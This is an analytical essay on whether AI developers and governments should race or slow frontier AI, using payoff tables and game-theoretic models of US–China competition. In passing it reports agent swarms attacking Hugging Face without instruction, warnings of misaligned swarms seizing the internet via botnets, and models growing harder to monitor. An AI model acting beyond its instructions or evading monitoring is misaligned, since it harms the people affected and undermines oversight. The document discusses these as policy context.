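# Choosing between competitive and precautionary AI strategies under deep uncertainty

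## The choice between racing and caution, and why probabilities do not settle it

The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide how fast development should go. Faster development brings the benefits of AI sooner and may secure an advantage over competitors, but it leaves less time to find out whether the systems are safe and to fix them if they aren't. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of the frontier systems, meaning the most capable at a given time, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much being first is worth, and what a rival would do if one side slowed down.

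The disagreement became a public quarrel in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he believed that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. Under his three-step plan, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators with the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments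 would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step.

In the best-known appeal for caution that autumn, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, a lead being the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If they slow by more, he argued, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that democracies would stay ahead.

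President Donald Trump rejected the first half and kept the second. He told reporters in Ireland the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should remain so, "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. By Monday he was calling the warnings a hoax. Asked about the essay that same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These replies were aimed mainly at the chip restrictions and the talk of a Chinese threat, so they are weak evidence of whether China would accept a slower pace. On Sunday, a senior Chinese security official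 had published his own warning about AI, though his concern was its use by hostile forces.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had already made a more modest request by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for a slowdown yet. They made the request on the grounds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

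By December the positions were more specific but not much closer together. The US government had signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies and opened a channel with the Chinese government on AI incidents. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and again rejected a pause. The same day OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people and also describes continued building as imperative. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back some of their own training.

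### Two strategies

A competitive strategy is to develop AI as fast as possible to reach or keep a lead over rivals. A precautionary strategy is to accept slower development to lower the chance of severe or irreversible harm, even without proof that the harm will come. Precaution ranges from pacing, which slows the growth of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up, to a pause, which stops that growth for a time.

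Few people's positions are purely competitive or purely precautionary. Amodei favours caution among American companies and competition with China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, opposes government limits but doesn't object to a worried company slowing itself down. In a post quoted by The Straits Times in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told such a company to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". They disagree partly about how great the danger is and partly about who should bear the burden of slowing down.

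### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

One way to settle such a dispute would be to estimate how likely and how good each outcome is under each strategy, then pick the strategy with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. This works for what economists call risk, where everyone accepts the probabilities. An insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn this year, but it can estimate how many will from its records of millions of houses.

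The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under Knightian uncertainty, people know what might happen but have no agreed basis for assigning probabilities. For example, an investor in an entirely new kind of business knows it may fail but has no record of earlier failures from which to estimate the odds.

Deep uncertainty goes further, because the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the model of the world, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. This definition follows Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who developed it at the RAND Corporation for long-range policy problems in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Including values matters because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do.

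In an example with invented numbers, two advisers agree that racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and caution a 10% chance. They also agree that their country will keep its lead if it races, but that if it is cautious and no catastrophe occurs, the rival has a 50% chance of overtaking it. Both score a catastrophe at 0 and a good outcome with their own country ahead at 100. They disagree only about how good the world would be if AI went well and the rival led, which the first adviser scores at 60 and the second at 90.

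Racing scores 0.8 × 100 = 80 for both advisers. Caution scores 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 72 for the first adviser, so racing is better. Caution scores 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90) = 85.5 for the second, so caution is better. The second adviser would choose caution even if the rival were certain to overtake, since 0.9 × 90 = 81. More research on the probabilities would not resolve their disagreement.

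The example also assumes a model in which racing always preserves the lead and the danger is the same whoever is ahead. Many of Amodei's critics would dispute the first assumption, and Amodei would dispute the second.

### Five unknowns

Any comparison of the two strategies depends mainly on five quantities: the chance of catastrophe, the size of the first-mover advantage, the rival's behaviour, the date of decisive capabilities, and the productivity of safety research. People who disagree about racing usually disagree about at least one of these, often without noticing which.

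Views on the chance of catastrophe range from nearly zero to nearly certain. Trump has said that the critics are raising things that "won't happen". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the present course to driving at speed through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only sane response is to stop the car. People disagree partly because they mean different things by "catastrophe". Amodei's most concrete warning is that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned AI swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could recover from such a disaster, so the chance of permanently losing human control needs a separate estimate.

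A single probability of doom is also not enough to judge whether slowing down helps. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so the odds are not fixed. If he is right, and it's hard to see how he could be wrong on this point, a decision-maker needs a separate probability for each strategy, and probably for each response by rivals too.

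The first-mover advantage is the extra value of reaching a decisive AI capability before a rival does. Trump's slogan implies that this advantage is nearly everything. The strongest reason to think it could be that large is recursive self-improvement. If better AI builds better AI, a lead of a few months might widen until nobody could close it. The opposing view is that power comes from putting AI to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models a year or two behind America's and tries to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If that strategy is sound, being first to a given model is worth much less than the slogan implies, and a country gives up less by slowing down. But the strategy is sound only if no runaway improvement occurs, and nobody yet knows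 whether it will.

If American AI companies slow down, Chinese companies may slow down too, rather than carry on at the same rate and eventually pass them, as is commonly assumed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that Chinese companies gain part of their speed by training on the outputs of American models, reusing methods that American companies have already proved, and reading what American researchers publish. A slower leader would give them less to copy. How much they would slow down is an empirical question. A harder question is how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could relax, and getting no clear answer. She argues that in practice the answer is always "further". Someone who wants a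 large enough lead before slowing down, but can't say how large, has no point at which to stop racing.

Companies also know little about each other. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its own restraint in September came at a "real competitive cost". *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI regards it as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. The company has decided to publish its own progress on the measure. If rivals did the same, companies could see one part of each other's behaviour.

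Expectations of when decisive capabilities will arrive also differ widely. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The Chinese strategy that Astral Codex Ten describes allows ten years to catch up with American chip production, which makes sense only if nothing decisive happens in the meantime.

Forecasts can also seem further apart than they are because they are about different events. For example, one forecaster might expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, in 2045, while another expects an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company by 2030. Both could be right if AI automated coding first and took another fifteen years to match people at law, management and medicine. The real dispute would be over whether automating coding would make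 AGI arrive sooner, which is the question of recursive self-improvement again. Some forecasts are also conditional. If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving this century, and 2045 is the median date assuming it does, then the forecast chance of AGI by 2045 is half of 70%, or 35%.

Decision-makers also need different dates from these two. Those who favour racing need to know when a lead becomes impossible to overturn, and those who favour caution need to know when a mistake becomes impossible to reverse. Either point might come well before AGI, or never.

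Safety productivity, the last of the five, is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The case for pacing depends on it, because extra time helps only if researchers can use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study, whereas current models show a great deal of it.

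Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, likewise called AI safety a "solvable problem", as The Business Times reported in *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. Optimism about safety research can therefore support either strategy. If the problem is tractable, extra time is valuable, but companies may also solve it at full speed. Pessimists are divided too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Some evidence supports the pessimists. OpenAI says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a month of safety work may achieve less later than it does now. A small delay may also achieve very little. Anthropic's first concrete step was to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help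 improve future ones, which Häggström found almost too inadequate to discuss.

### Waiting for evidence

Waiting until more is known about the five unknowns has risks, as does acting now. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they have prepared for it or when it can no longer be reversed.

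Companies keep training models while a government deliberates, so a government that postpones its decision for a year has chosen to let companies set the pace for that year. Under strong competition, that is close to choosing the competitive strategy. Amodei concedes that legislation is slow and AI is fast, and he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Conversely, a company that refuses to proceed until someone proves its next model safe has chosen to pause, and it may fall permanently behind its competitors.

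New evidence does not always narrow the dispute either. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei sees it as a preview of what a more capable swarm would do, but someone else could conclude from the same facts that today's failures are survivable and that companies learn from them. The best argument against stopping very early is that some evidence becomes available only as capability grows, but the informative failures may not come before the irreversible ones.

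### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibria

Rivals watch and respond to each other, although the discussion so far has treated the rival as one more uncertain fact. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices of this kind. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, two AI companies each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

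| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone, because a company that stopped racing by itself would fall from 2 to 1.

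Racing is no longer dominant if the payoff for racing ahead of a restrained rival falls from 4 to 2 for both companies and the other payoffs stay the same. The payoff could be this low because racing ahead is dangerous or because the prize for being first is small. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, and mutual restraint becomes a second equilibrium alongside mutual racing.

Much of the September argument was about which numbers belong in such a table. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, which is how companies behave when slowing down alone would put them at too great a disadvantage. Sacks, by contrast, argued that AI companies face massive product liability if their systems enable a damaging cyberattack, and so have selfish reasons to slow down when a model frightens them,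 whatever their competitors do.

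## Stating the decision in both frames

Before putting numbers into a payoff table, an analyst has to specify who is deciding, over what period, what the options are, which states of the world are possible, and which outcomes count as losses.

"Should we slow down?" means something different to an AI company than to the US government because they have different powers. A company can postpone its own next training run, but it can't restrict its competitors or stop chip exports to China. The government can do both, although it can't tell a Chinese company what to do.

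The length of time the decision covers also matters. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years. If he is right, a one-year plan may miss most of the danger, and a twenty-year plan can't be based on the chip gap lasting.

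A state of the world is a combination of facts that the decision-maker cannot choose. If each of the five unknowns has just a high and a low value, there are 2⁵ = 32 states. It is easier to begin with two questions: whether developers can control very capable AI, and whether the rival would slow down too. The rival's response is part of the state rather than an option because a government can only seek a negotiated pause, and the rival may refuse or cheat.

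For example, a decision might be how fast the US government should let American companies advance the AI frontier over the next three years. The government wants to avoid both an AI catastrophe and Chinese dominance, but it doesn't know whether the companies can control what they build or whether China would slow down too.

### What counts as a loss

Most people leave out one of those last two losses, or mention it and then ignore it. Which one they neglect depends on their frame, meaning how they describe the problem.

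| | Competitive frame | Precautionary frame |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | A rival's dominance | Irreversible harm from AI |
| Effect of delay | A cost, because the rival gains ground | Protection, because safety work can catch up |
| Who must prove their case | Whoever wants to slow down | Whoever wants to go ahead |
| Usual blind spot | The winner may lose control of its AI | A less careful rival may use the delay to get ahead |

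The competitive frame rests on a claim about how much power AI could give governments. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that authoritarian governments have always depended on people for surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. The next month, Amodei compared a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If a gap of that size is decisive, every month of delay is a serious loss. The political scientist Sarah Kreps also thinks delay is dangerous, but for a reason that doesn't depend on who wins. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows what rivals' AI can do, and that a faster and more transparent race would shorten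 that period.

Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that the speed itself is the danger, because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. He has the stronger argument unless racing countries really are transparent, and they have obvious reasons not to be.

The competitive frame leaves out the risks to the winner, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues are substantial. A country that wins the race but then loses control of its AI never gets the dominance it wanted. The frame also makes it easy to forget that AI can be abused at home. Amodei himself ranks democracies with strong AI second on his list of possible abusers, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also includes AI companies.

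People who use the precautionary frame tend to forget who gains from the delay, and that slower progress postpones medical and economic benefits. They may also define irreversible harm too narrowly. Amodei's January essay describes governments that use AI to find and suppress dissent before it can spread, and that their citizens could hardly ever overthrow. Such a dictatorship would be an irreversible harm by the precautionary frame's own standard. So each side has its own reasons to count the loss that concerns the other.

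### Five options and two losses

"Race or stop" is also too short a list of options. A government has at least five:

- Full speed, with companies developing AI as fast as they can under ordinary law.
- Full speed with a safety minimum, which every frontier model must meet before release.
- Pacing on conditions, under which capability may grow only as fast as safety work reaches agreed milestones.
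- A unilateral pause, which one side keeps to whatever its rivals do.
- A negotiated pause, in which rivals agree to stop together and check on each other.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a safety minimum. Outside assessors would test powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three (as summarised in Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would cover a few large companies and set no limit on how fast capability grows, but hard enough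 tests would in practice turn the minimum into a form of pacing.

It is a mistake to rule out an option because it looks politically impossible. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was calling for a slowdown. A government can also spend money now to make an option available later. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit. The aim is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

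The table below puts both losses together to show how each frame affects the choice. The figures are invented. They give the percentage chance of each loss, and no future counts toward both.

| Option | Irreversible harm | Rival's dominance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Full speed with a safety minimum | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Pacing on conditions | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Unilateral pause | 12 | 35 | 47 |
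| Seeking a negotiated pause | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Someone who considers only irreversible harm will seek a negotiated pause, while someone who considers only the rival's dominance will choose full speed. If the two losses are equally bad, pacing is the best option.

The losses need not be equally bad. Suppose a rival's dominance is *w* times as bad as irreversible harm. The expected loss is 10 + 9*w* from pacing and 15 + 6*w* from a safety minimum, so pacing is better as long as *w* is below about 1.7. The same comparison across the other rows shows that the negotiated pause is best if *w* is below 0.5, the safety minimum is best between about 1.7 and 5, and full speed is best only above 5. Anyone defending full speed with these figures would have to say that the rival's dominance is more than five times as bad as an irreversible AI catastrophe. Most supporters of racing don't believe that. They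 would dispute the 20% instead, and the table makes that disagreement explicit.

The unilateral pause does worse than pacing at any weight, because pacing has a lower chance of each loss. This result depends on assuming that the rival carries on, takes the lead and perhaps causes the catastrophe itself. Anyone who expects the rival to slow down as well would need different figures.

### The entente strategy

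The "entente" strategy is a well-known proposal that tries to avoid both losses. Amodei set it out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and credited it to a draft from RAND, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits, until other countries found it better to join than to compete.

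In his January 2026 essay, Amodei gave more weight to safety. He argued that denying chips to autocracies would slow them down for a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. He expected only a "slight moderation" in the pace of development.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the original version in 2024, arguing that if the West pursues an entente, China will almost certainly race as well, and both sides will cut corners. He called this a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case it makes no difference who builds it first. He would let companies develop controllable AI tools at full speed but would prohibit AGI until its developer could give a quantitative guarantee of safety, as regulators already require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thinks the United States and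 China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, much as they did for medicines and aircraft.

Amodei's newer version partly addresses this objection. A country can gain a lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up, and a lead gained through chip controls gives that country more room for caution. Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness, because countries will adopt his rules out of self-interest only if their leaders agree that AGI is uncontrollable. If Chinese leaders thought their engineers could control it, an American prohibition would give them a reason to hurry.

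Even so, the entente is a safety strategy only if democracies use their lead to make AI safer, and nothing in it requires them to. Qian found in Washington that people who want a lead before they relax often can't say how large it must be. Chip controls may also persuade China that it is in a race, however the United States uses the time it gains.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. A government can dominate the world with AI only if it controls the AI. If control would fail in 80% of futures regardless of who developed the AI first, a dictatorship that rules through AI could arise in at most 20%. If control would fail in only 10%, the figure could be as high as 90%. Tegmark's view is close to the first case, and the entente makes sense only in something like the second.

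Another critique, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, rejects the premise that autocracy is what makes a rival dangerous. It points out that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself, and says Americans should ask whether China is aggressive abroad. This is a fair correction, because people filling in the "rival's dominance" column need to say what the rival would do with its lead. Amodei might answer that nobody should have to rely on the restraint of a government with overwhelming power, but that worry also applies to an American lead.

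### How much the frame changes people's judgement

Two older studies looked at how people use the competitive frame and whether it persuades anyone. In one, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for descriptions of AI as a contest, such as "arms race" or "Sputnik moment", and sorted them by whether the speaker wanted to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the comparison. The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The study shows who used the language, but not whether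 it changed anyone's mind.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tested persuasion in an experiment. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and some then read one of three short news articles. The first made a nationalist case for the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk to warn that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to our common humanity. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race. The Hawking article also had little effect, which is odd because its warning was the same, so the 27% may not be a reliable guide to other messages.

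The same respondents weakly supported both military investment and cooperation with China. Their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people did not see a choice between the two until someone explained it.

Recent polls fit that finding. In spring 2025, 72% of Americans rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). That question didn't include a tradeoff. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey that did, and most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The polls also differed in their samples and dates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wording. Pew Research Center (2026) found a difference by party in June, when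 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports the clearest of the newer experiments. Researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of the technological rivalry with the United States or of American sanctions. Those users became more willing to share their personal data with private companies, which the researchers think was probably due to nationalism. Fear of a rival made people more willing to give up a protection, although privacy is a much smaller matter than control of AI.

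Evidence on AI strategy itself is thinner. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* was a pilot with 42 people, about half of whom read about a US–China crisis before estimating the chances of cooperation. It was far too small to settle anything, and its author called for better experiments. On the precautionary side, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms in people's own lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more effectively than talk of extinction. This is useful to campaigners, but it doesn't show a decision-maker which danger is greater.

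### Fear of a rival as an argument against safeguards

For years, companies have used the competitive frame to resist regulation. When the US Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead, as Transformer recounts. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead.

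In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. He argues that it depends on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them. The first is that a lead will last, but he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that safety rules slow companies down a great deal, but he says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help innovation. The third is that going faster without such rules makes a country safer, but he argues that deregulation spreads dangerous capabilities to adversaries and leaves every country exposed.

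His case against abolishing basic safeguards is strong, but it doesn't apply to every kind of slowdown. Much of the research behind his second point concerns environmental rules, and a rule that makes cars cleaner is not much like a limit on how fast models may improve. His first point can also work against caution, because a lead that disappears in months leaves little time for safety work. Test scores also don't capture every kind of lead. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this advantage was growing.

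The rivalry can be real even though companies exploit the fear of it. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China would gain from any agreement that slowed everyone else, because it is behind in models and chips. The institute expects American courts to enforce such an agreement and the Chinese Communist Party to ignore it.

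It is less clear that China is racing towards the same goal. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, never mentions AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that talk of a race deepens mistrust between the two countries when they most need to cooperate. China could still become dominant, since a fast-follow strategy does not depend on reaching AGI first. The table should therefore include a rival's dominance, but its probability should be based on evidence about what China is doing, not on how often American companies mention it.

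## Working out which game is being played

Two governments can agree about every danger of AI and still race, because each has to allow for what the other will do. Whether they can avoid this depends on which game they are in. The earlier example of two AI companies began as a prisoner's dilemma, because each did better by racing whatever the other did, although both preferred mutual restraint to a mutual race. It became a coordination game when the payoff for racing ahead of a restrained rival fell enough to make mutual restraint a second equilibrium. A promise to hold back does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to do the same, so the problem is trust.

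### The RAND model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) distinguish the two games using only four quantities. Two countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives B, the value of using a technology that somebody else built first. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control.

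The loss c can be read as an average over possible outcomes. For example, if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for each country on the same scale, and racing adds a 10% chance of one, c is 20.

Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is also cautious can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, while one that races can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Racing raises the chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so racing is the better choice if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is more than c.

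Now suppose the rival races. A country that also races can expect 0.5A + 0.5B − c, and one that stays cautious can expect xA + (1 − x)B − c. Racing is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which doesn't depend on c because both sums include it.

With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the extra speed is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows what one country can expect when c is below 12 and when it is above.

| | c = 8 | c = 20 |
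|---|---|---|
| **Racing against a cautious rival** | 74 | 62 |
| **Both cautious** | 70 | 70 |
| **Both racing** | 62 | 50 |
| **Caution against a racing rival** | 50 | 38 |

When c is 8, a country does better to race whether its rival is cautious (74 rather than 70) or racing (62 rather than 50). Both countries therefore race and get 62 each, although they would get 70 each if both were cautious, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, a country does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious (70 rather than 62) and to race if its rival races (50 rather than 38), which makes this a coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls it a trust dilemma, and argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) takes this form because such a race is so dangerous.

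Even in a coordination game, cooperation may fail. At c = 20, caution is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will hold back is above 60%. In this example the required chance is always 12 divided by c, so as the danger grows, caution makes sense even with a less trustworthy rival. At c = 120, the required chance is only 10%. But a country that is certain its rival will race should race too, however great the danger.

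The game can also change while the danger stays the same. Suppose coming second is worth 80 instead of 40, because a country can gain nearly as much by using AI as by inventing it. China's fast-follow strategy is based on a similar assumption. The extra speed is then worth only 0.2 × 20 = 4, and a loss of 8 is enough to produce a coordination game. Offering to share AI's benefits with the loser, which is part of Amodei's entente strategy, has the same effect if the rival believes the offer.

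### Whether caution helps against a rival who races

The RAND result depends heavily on the assumption that if only one country races, both still bear the whole of c, even if the cautious country comes first. Caution against a racer therefore reduces the cautious country's chance of winning without making it any safer.

Two racers could well be more dangerous than one, because each might lose control of its AI and each might fear the other enough to go to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could lead nuclear powers to automate decisions about launching weapons. A race could also make each side fear that the balance of power was shifting against it, and such fears can start wars even when mistaken.

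Suppose one racer lowers both countries' payoffs by 8 and two racers lower them by 24. A country now gets 74 for racing alone, 70 if both are cautious, 50 for caution against a racer and 46 if both race. It does better by racing if its rival is cautious, and by being cautious if its rival races. Game theorists call this chicken, after drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they reach that view with a fixed c. They also say that extra risk from a second racer could change their results.

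With the same values of A, B and x, racing alone is worthwhile if one racer causes a loss of less than 12, and joining a rival's race is worthwhile if the second racer adds a loss of less than 12. Each condition may or may not hold, so there are four possible games.

| | Second racer adds less than 12 | Second racer adds more than 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **One racer costs less than 12** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
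| **One racer costs more than 12** | Coordination game | Restraint is dominant |

Restraint is the dominant strategy if, for example, one country racing causes 20 units of harm and both racing causes 40. Each country is then better off holding back whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

A simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides some evidence that caution can help against a racer. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind. With Gan's illustrative inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced level of AI in the model. If the figures are even roughly right, the RAND assumption is badly wrong. But Gan also finds that some domestic limits on the leader raise the global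 risk, because they slow the leader late in the process and let the follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

### What changes when countries choose repeatedly

Countries can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in each round. In each round, there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI and the game continues. Otherwise, AGI arrives and the countries receive the payoffs described above. Until then, they earn something from ordinary AI progress, for example from selling the models they already have. Let C be what a country earns per round if both are cautious, and F what it earns per round by racing against a cautious rival.

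If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it, mutual caution is an equilibrium when ((1 − p)/p) × (12 − c) is less than C − F. If p = 0.8, AGI arrives after five rounds on average. With c = 8, the left side is 1, so caution has to earn over 1 point more per round than racing. That seems unlikely, since faster development would normally bring in more revenue. With c = 20, the left side is −2, so mutual caution stops being an equilibrium if racing earns at least 2 extra points per round, even though the game would otherwise be a coordination game.

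Repeated choices help more if each country can respond to what the other did. Suppose both promise to stay cautious, but each will race permanently if it catches the other racing, a policy game theorists call a grim trigger. Ignoring interim payoffs, a country that cheats gains its advantage of 12 only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, which has probability 1 − p. It loses c in any case, because both countries race once the rival finds out. Mutual caution therefore holds if c is greater than 12(1 − p).

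With c = 8, that requires p to be above one third. At p = 0.8, a country can expect 70 if it keeps its promise and 64.4 if it cheats. So two countries that would both race if they chose only once can restrain themselves when they choose repeatedly.

In practice, a round is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. AGI probably won't arrive within a one-month round, but a cheater may reach it within a three-year one. Verification is important because it shortens the round.

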